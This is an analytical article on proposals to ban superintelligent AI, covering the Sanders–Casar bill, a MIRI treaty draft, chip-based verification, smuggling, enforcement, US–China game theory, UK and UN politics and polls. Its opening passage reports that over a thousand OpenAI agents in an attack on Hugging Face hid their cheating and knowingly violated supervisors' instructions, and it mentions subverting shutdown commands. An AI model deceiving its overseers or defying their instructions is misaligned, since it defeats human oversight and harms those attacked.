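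Sanders's announcement of the proposed ban cited the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part, tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This behavior is deception in the ordinary sense. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

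Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs, so he clearly does not aim to ban ordinary chatbots. But a judge would have to apply the bill's text, whatever its sponsors intended. The sponsors could fix much of this by stating how much help with weapons is too much, as company frameworks try to do, and by treating deception as a fault that a developer must correct. The early summary already treats some dangers this way, since it would have the agency supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

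A higher capability threshold would exempt existing models, but it would be harder to tell which future models crossed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the AI covered by the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement as "vastly more capable than humans". No current chatbot fits that description, but regulators could not say when a new one would.

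### Compute or capability?

LawAI, a legal research organisation, suggested criteria for such definitions in its comments on a California policy report. They include how closely a definition tracks risk and how well it resists circumvention. A definition based on capability tracks risk more closely than one based on compute. A ban defined by compute would stop a 2 × 10^24 FLOP model that only forecasts the weather, unless officials granted an exemption, and would miss a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP by a new method.

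Compute has the advantage that developers can calculate it before training. That matters especially when the penalty is 20 years in prison. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids.

Regulators can also apply a compute threshold before a system is built. A capability test can detect superintelligence only after someone has built it, which is too late if supporters of a ban are right that the first such system could be fatal.

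Both proposals combine capability and compute rules. The MIRI draft limits compute to prevent a capability, and the Sanders–Casar bill bans a capability but relies on compute for its pause. The bill would be easier to enforce if it reserved prison for people who knowingly exceeded a stated compute limit or defied an order to stop. Engineers would then not have to guess what a court might call superintelligence, and the new department could issue stop orders for smaller systems when tests showed specific dangerous abilities.

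## Could a ban be verified and enforced?

Governments could check most of a ban by tracking chips. Anyone can copy code or a training method in seconds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each, use a lot of electricity and come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, three companies make nearly all the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging supply chain, but still think monitoring chip production is quite feasible.

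Koopmanschap and Barten divide verifying compliance with an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that chips in monitored data centres do nothing forbidden, that every new chip goes into a monitored data centre, and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. The first two tasks should stay manageable even under a strict compute limit. The third gets much harder as the limit falls, because a smaller hidden cluster is enough to exceed it.

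The tools for these tasks are at very different stages of development. Ansari rated 20 of them on a four-point scale, and some have versions at more than one stage.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Near-term | Chip registers, software that checks a chip's location, identity checks on cloud customers |
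| Needs research and development | Chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments supply digital keys |

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, paperwork and spies.

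### Registers and sales records

Under the MIRI draft, each government would report the location, type and number of chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available. It would also give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so nobody could write them off and then repair them in secret.

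A register shows only what owners declare, so inspectors would compare it with sales records. If Nvidia's records show that a company bought 5,000 chips and the register lists 4,000, the company would have to explain the difference. This comparison works best for new chips, which monitors could follow from the factory to the data centre. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors monitor the exits of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles there and sometimes X-ray them. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so monitors would have to work inside the factories. Governments could stop production at any factory they could not monitor.

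Older chips would take longer to find. Under a timetable in the draft's appendix, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take two years, so many small clusters would miss the draft's 120-day registration deadline.

### Inspecting data centres

An inspector inside a building can easily tell whether it is a large data centre. Permanent inspection is routine in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

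Suspicious undeclared sites would need challenge inspections, which one country demands of another at short notice. The MIRI draft would require the host to grant access within 24 hours, during which other members could watch the site and check vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, which is enough to follow up good tips but far too few to search every plausible building.

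A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would keep the inspectors out. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has ever demanded one.

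### What satellites and power meters can find

How easily governments can find a hidden data centre depends on how large a training run they want to prevent. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 running for 90 days performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The number of chips a run needs is its size divided by this figure. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that a facility draws about 1 kilowatt per chip. An H100 alone draws 700 watts.

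| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | 32 MW | $1 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | 3.2 MW | $100 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 | 0.32 MW | $10 million |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if the owner doesn't try to hide them. The clearest sign is the cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s is fairly small but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger ones. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

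Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10 MW figure from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software found every data centre above that size in a sample of satellite images and missed all four below it. One of those four used 3.2 MW, the same power as the 10^25 FLOP run in the table. Intelligence agencies may do better than one public study, but to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP they would still have to find facilities a thirtieth the size of those that satellites reliably detect.

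Electricity records have similar limits. AI data centres tend to use a steady amount of power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Inspectors looking for a 10 MW load would still have a manageable list of places to visit, but a 0.1 MW facility would be one of millions of ordinary business customers.

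These figures also assume that the violator completes the 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. Over a year, the same run would need about 8,000 H100s and 8 MW, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably.

### Monitoring the chips themselves

Engineers could build some of the checks into the chips. Location checks are the closest to being ready. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain a secure component that could send the replies, but an owner who wants to hide a chip can decline to install the necessary software.

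Chips could also be designed to count their operations, or to slow down or stop unless an authority kept renewing a digital licence. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but they were designed for finding faults, not for preventing owners from falsifying the count. Developing secure versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started now, governments could rely on them sometime between 2032 and 2034. By then, chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the new features everywhere.

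No chip can fully resist a government with a specialist laboratory. Ansari therefore proposes the standard used for nuclear inspections, which is that tampering must leave evidence. A state could open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would be slow and leave marks that inspectors could find. Ansari considers a hidden flaw added at the factory a greater danger, because it could affect an entire production run.

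Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to work out from outside what a data centre is doing. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to evade detection. Even at that accuracy, there would be many false alarms if forbidden jobs were rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs, along with about 500 legal ones.

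Inspectors could rerun samples of an operator's computing work to check its records. If the operator had falsified 1% of them, rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces of work would expose at least one false record 95% of the time. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than inference does.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about monitored data centres because inspectors can always turn the power off if other measures fail. But this applies only to chips that inspectors can reach. The MIRI draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, where a government that wanted to cheat could put a forbidden project.

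Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a data centre legally running an existing model is using it to develop better training methods.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Human sources can reveal a secret project whatever the size of the building it occupies. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

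Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI, which is a fairly small number to watch. Inspectors could interview them, as chemical weapons inspectors already interview factory staff, and notice when several leave their jobs at once. Intelligence agencies could also look for payments for chips, intercept messages and recruit sources. Scher also lists lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not found them reliable for screening. All of these methods can work now, but nobody can predict how likely they are to uncover a particular project.

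### Missing and smuggled chips

Many existing chips would be hard to register because their owners aren't publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Some of these chips are in China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. This figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts from chips that court cases and news reports described as diverted, then allows for undetected smuggling. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their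 likely sales. Their agreement lends some support to the combined figure, although they rely on some of the same news reports.

Trade figures are further evidence of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted by Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had not previously acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described a new Nvidia system for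 detecting smuggling but said that no company could stop it alone.

The smuggled chips matter a great deal for a ban because 660,000 H100s could supply about 20 clusters, each capable of 10^26 FLOP in a 90-day run, or about 2,000 clusters, each capable of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

Supporters of a ban can reply that today's export controls are a poor test of a treaty. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so the United States is trying to stop a trade that Chinese authorities have little reason to stop. If China joined a ban, its police would be looking for unregistered chips too. But this assumes that the Chinese government would want to find them, and if it wanted a secret reserve, the smuggled chips would be an obvious source.

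Chips also become obsolete within a few years, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. So the missing chips will make up a shrinking share of the total. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Delay also makes the search harder, because more chips leave the factory untracked.

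Some restricted users can use chips remotely without moving them. At the same hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this with advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A ban would handle this better than export controls do, because inspectors would monitor data centres in every country that had joined, wherever the customers were.

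### Secret state projects

Unlike a smuggler, a government can build on military land, control who enters and punish anyone who talks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a data centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if a state actively hid it, though the larger one would be hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues think burying the power lines is unlikely to hide such a project, since satellites could see the construction. They suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

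A secret project still needs chips, electricity, builders and researchers, and any of these could reveal it. If five methods of detection each had an independent 20% chance of finding it in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67% in one year and 89% over two. But a capable intelligence service would try to defeat several methods at once, so the real chance is probably lower. A project is easier to catch while the state is still assembling it, because the training run may last only a few months.

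### Research that needs little hardware

Restrictions on research are the hardest part of the MIRI draft to verify. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea works in large models, and many promising ideas fail at that stage. A ban on large training runs would therefore make secret research less productive, even if nobody caught the small experiments. Auditors could work full-time inside former AI companies, and software could check the companies' code for forbidden methods.

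Criminal penalties would also deter many people. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12% a year (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12). That is below the 17% at which the MIRI limits could last thirty years. But progress would probably slow by less, since researchers who continued would drop their weakest ideas first, and AI systems could do some of the work of those who stopped.

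### What happens after a breach

Detecting a violation has little effect unless it leads to a response. Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast for diplomacy, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three days.

If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions" against members and non-members. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Other members would promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

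A country under attack might ignore that promise, and a non-member would not have made it. The legal case is also disputed. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter describes this right as applying when an armed attack occurs. Many governments would deny that a training run, however dangerous, is an armed attack.

Sanctions and a chip embargo could put strong pressure on a small country that buys its chips abroad, but would put much less on the United States or China. Either could block a council decision against itself, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. In practice, if one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own AI development. That threat may deter both, but carrying it out would end the ban.

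A mistake could also start a war. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found. A hidden data centre would be easier to confuse with a harmless facility, because its power use and cooling resemble those of other industries. A state considering an attack should therefore demand an inspection first, unless a dangerous training run is about to finish, when it would also have the least time to check its evidence.

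Force has sometimes delayed a weapons programme without causing a world war. In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is weak evidence of what would happen if a ban were enforced against a nuclear power.

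### How arms control has worked

Supporters of a ban most often compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and most have never built a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined, cheated and left. In North Korea's case, verification worked, but nobody was willing or able to enforce the treaty. IAEA inspectors, helped by member states' intelligence, suspected that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

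Four new nuclear powers in half a century is a tolerable record for a treaty meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but the same record would be a complete failure for a ban on superintelligence if its supporters are right that one such system could kill everyone. Chips are also harder to control than plutonium in some ways, because they give off no radiation and millions of them are already in ordinary commercial use.

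The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better for sites that governments declared than for what they hid. Its members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its air force used chemical weapons again in 2017.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a much larger scale. The treaty took effect in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a founding member, and it had no system of inspections. Soviet laboratories kept developing weapons in a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist,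 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

An AI treaty with inspectors would be better protected against cheating than the Biological Weapons Convention, and data centres are easier to see than laboratories. But the Soviet bioweapons programme suggests that whistleblowers can't be relied on to expose violations. If each of 10,000 employees had had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the programme each year, someone would almost certainly have done so in the first year, but it took 14 years. Fear of superintelligence might make AI researchers more willing to speak, although the Soviet scientists also knew that their work could kill enormous numbers of people.

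Negotiators have sometimes dealt with verification problems by banning only what they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to monitor. An AI treaty could likewise ban only training runs large enough for inspectors to detect reliably, but smaller runs might still produce dangerous AI.

### How much compliance is enough?

A ban could fail even if nearly every chip were in a monitored data centre. If 99% of the 20.2 million chips were registered and all were as fast as an H100, about 200,000 would be missing. Those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in five months if they were in a single cluster, but they would be much less dangerous if they were split into 2,000 clusters of 100. The size of the largest hidden cluster therefore matters more than the overall compliance rate, although developers might spread training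 over many small sites.

The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to complete different runs at 40% of their top speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in a month but would need eight years to match the largest training runs of 2025. If AI becomes dangerous only beyond the scale of those runs, the treaty could survive many small violations. A low limit leaves a margin between the first violation and a disaster, so it is useful even if inspectors cannot fully enforce it. Governments would then mainly have to find every cluster of around 10,000 H100s, which is possible now unless a state hides one well.

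That margin lasts only while training methods stay much the same. If their efficiency tripled every year, after four years the cluster of 1,000 could match those 2025 runs in about five weeks instead of eight years. With gains of 12% a year, it would still need about five years.

Scher and colleagues call their proposed agreement technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. That is plausible for the first several years if the United States and China both want it to work. Over decades, the ban would depend on stopping research that needs only eight chips and on neither government running a secret project, and nobody yet has a reliable way to verify either condition.

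## Would governments agree to a ban?

Inspections matter only if the United States and China sign the agreement. Each government would compare a mutual stop with two alternatives: it wins the race, or it stops while its rival continues.

### When racing pays

A simple model shows how that choice depends on the danger. Score the outcome in which both countries stop as 0, winning the race as +10, losing it as −10, and a disaster that ruins both countries as −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster. Let p be the chance that a race ends in disaster, whether one country runs it or two. A country that races alone then expects

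10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

The table gives the expected score for the United States at two values of p. China's scores mirror these, and all the numbers are hypothetical.

| What the countries do | 2% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| US races, China stops | +7.8 | −12 |
| US stops, China races | −11.8 | −28 |
| Both race | −2 | −20 |

At 2%, the United States does better by racing whether or not China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side will stop unless an agreement penalizes cheating heavily.

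At a 20% risk of disaster, each country wants to stop if the other stops, because even winning is not worth the risk. But each still races if the other does, because stopping alone would leave it behind and exposed to the same disaster. This is an assurance game, in which both countries want the agreement and hold back only if they distrust each other. With these scores, the game becomes an assurance game once the risk of disaster rises above about 9%.

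Both governments would have to believe in the danger to agree to a ban. If China put the risk at 20% and the United States put it at 2%, the United States would race. China would then race too, even though it expected a score of −20.

A country that expects to win is even harder to persuade. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and a 2% risk of disaster, it expects +3.9 from a race and would refuse even a ban that nobody could break. China, with a 20% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, expects −7.9 and would sign. If each government thought its own chance of winning was 80%, neither would sign.

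Verification changes the second game much more than the first. At a 20% risk of disaster, the United States should stop if it thinks the chance that China will secretly cheat is below 60%. At a 12% risk, that chance must be below about 27%. If inspectors could stop two-thirds of cheating before it did any harm, a 60% chance of attempted cheating would become a 20% chance of successful cheating, and stopping would make sense at the 12% risk too. At a 2% risk, even certainty that China had stopped would not be enough by itself to make stopping worthwhile, because racing is most advantageous when the rival has stopped.

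The model leaves out other countries, the benefits of AI that a ban would forgo, and the possibility that a country racing alone might be more careful. It also treats a government as one person with one set of beliefs. Still, it fits what analysts told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. President Trump's summary was "Whoever wins with AI wins", which implies a large prize and a small risk.

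### Britain's bill and the government's refusal

The campaign for a ban has gone furthest in the British Parliament. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK.

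The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Besides banning superintelligent AI, the bill would create powers to monitor and control AI development. Such a law would matter more in Britain than the country's share of the world's chips suggests, because Google DeepMind is based in London. But Google could move the banned work abroad, so the bill's supporters also want a treaty.

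*More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter dated 11 September that asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others.

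The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. This was consistent with its policy in July, when a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" and supporting safeguards through the AI Security Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Without the government's support, the bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to propose a law but doesn't guarantee further time. Its second reading, where MPs debate a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

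The seventy signatories are a small minority of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses, but the letter is still informative because former ministers from rival parties don't usually sign up to a cause they think will embarrass them.

### What leaders said at the United Nations

Two weeks later, AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the week for the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

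On 23 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could threaten humanity. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

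These requests fall far short of a ban, since a company could meet every one of them and keep building more powerful models. They do weaken the objection that officials are inventing dangers the industry does not recognise. A sceptic can answer that established companies often welcome rules their smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not ask for a halt either. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against dividing the world into technological camps, and recommended open-source models. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the company heads were right and that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards during its G20 presidency. His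 government, which had rejected Sobel's bill less than two weeks earlier, evidently prefers common standards to a ban and may also see little point in Britain stopping alone.

Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to license AI systems before development, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement. Nothing the countries adopted that week required any of these measures.

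### The Trump–Xi dialogue

American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. They held another during trade talks in the United States, just before the UN meetings. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as the first within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

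The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two leaders are discussing a ban on superintelligence. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". A treaty would need both governments to agree on what the term covers.

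The incident channel is also vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nobody has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each government would have to tell the other. For example, if a Chinese company's AI agents hacked an American hospital during a test, Beijing might regard it as an ordinary cybercrime, a private company's accident or an incident to report within the hour.

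Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, named three likely subjects for the next round:

- common definitions of serious risk and severe loss of control
- which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one
- a wider role for other countries in AI governance

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a similar agenda. He said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help a future treaty, because inspectors would need some of the same definitions and tests. But neither agenda includes a limit on development.

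The two governments had planned the next round of their AI dialogue for November. Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

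The Shenzhen meeting did produce one substantive statement. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden made a similar statement in 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each side gives up little by agreeing to this, since neither wants software to start a war by itself, and the agreement does not limit how capable the software can be.

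Competition continued throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. In the model above, a government talks this way when it expects to win. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

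### How to read China's statements

Chinese officials often sound more willing than American ones. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control at all times, according to the official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology on the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

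That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further in an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A LessWrong post, "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is not just a message for foreigners.

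But an essay can make an idea respectable without a government adopting it as policy. Xi's phrase about human control is also compatible with building the most powerful AI in the world, as long as people or the Communist Party stay in charge of it. Almost every AI company would accept the phrase.

China would also benefit from a halt in ways unrelated to safety. If it is behind, a worldwide limit would cancel the American lead, as in the version of the model where the likely loser gladly signs. Safety talks also let Beijing complain about chip controls. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supports the dialogue and accuses Washington of contradicting itself by asking for cooperation while restricting technology exports. These motives don't make China's concern about safety insincere, since a government can fear a technology and also want its rival to slow down.

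Two of China's stated positions would complicate a treaty. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but MIRI's draft would start with a council of two members. Fu's support for open-source models also conflicts with a ban, because parameters cannot be recalled once they are published.

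Actions that require China to give something up would be better evidence than speeches. It could stop one of its companies from training a larger model, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. It has taken smaller steps at home. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (November 2026). The same test applies to the United States, which now controls the release of some models but has not offered to limit its companies' training runs.

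### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for slowing AI, but support for a ban depends much more on what the question says.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US, published October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
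| Future of Life Institute, US, autumn 2025 | What should happen with superhuman AI | 64% said not to develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Whether to outlaw the development of smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |

AP-NORC found that majorities of both major American parties say AI is moving "too fast", but a person who thinks so might want stricter testing, a slower pace, a pause or a ban. The Quinnipiac result, which Our World in Data cites in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026), measures worry, not support for any policy, and someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a 1% risk.

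The last two polls come closer to measuring support for a ban, but organisations campaigning for a ban paid for both polls. The American figure of 64% includes both people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who would never allow it. It therefore shows support for a conditional prohibition like the one in the October 2025 statement. Neither poll shows how many people would still want a ban if China refused to join, if inspectors had to monitor private data centres, or if the ban also stopped models well short of superintelligence, as MIRI's draft would.

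"Global Attitudes on AI 2026", an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Asian and Latin American governments would therefore face less public pressure to support a ban in treaty talks.

Voters who worry about AI can also support measures other than a ban. An AP-NORC poll cited by Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. A candidate can respond to that concern by opposing a local data centre. After the November midterms, Transformer judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

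### Asking a court instead

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for politicians to act. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development," Claims Journal, November 2026).

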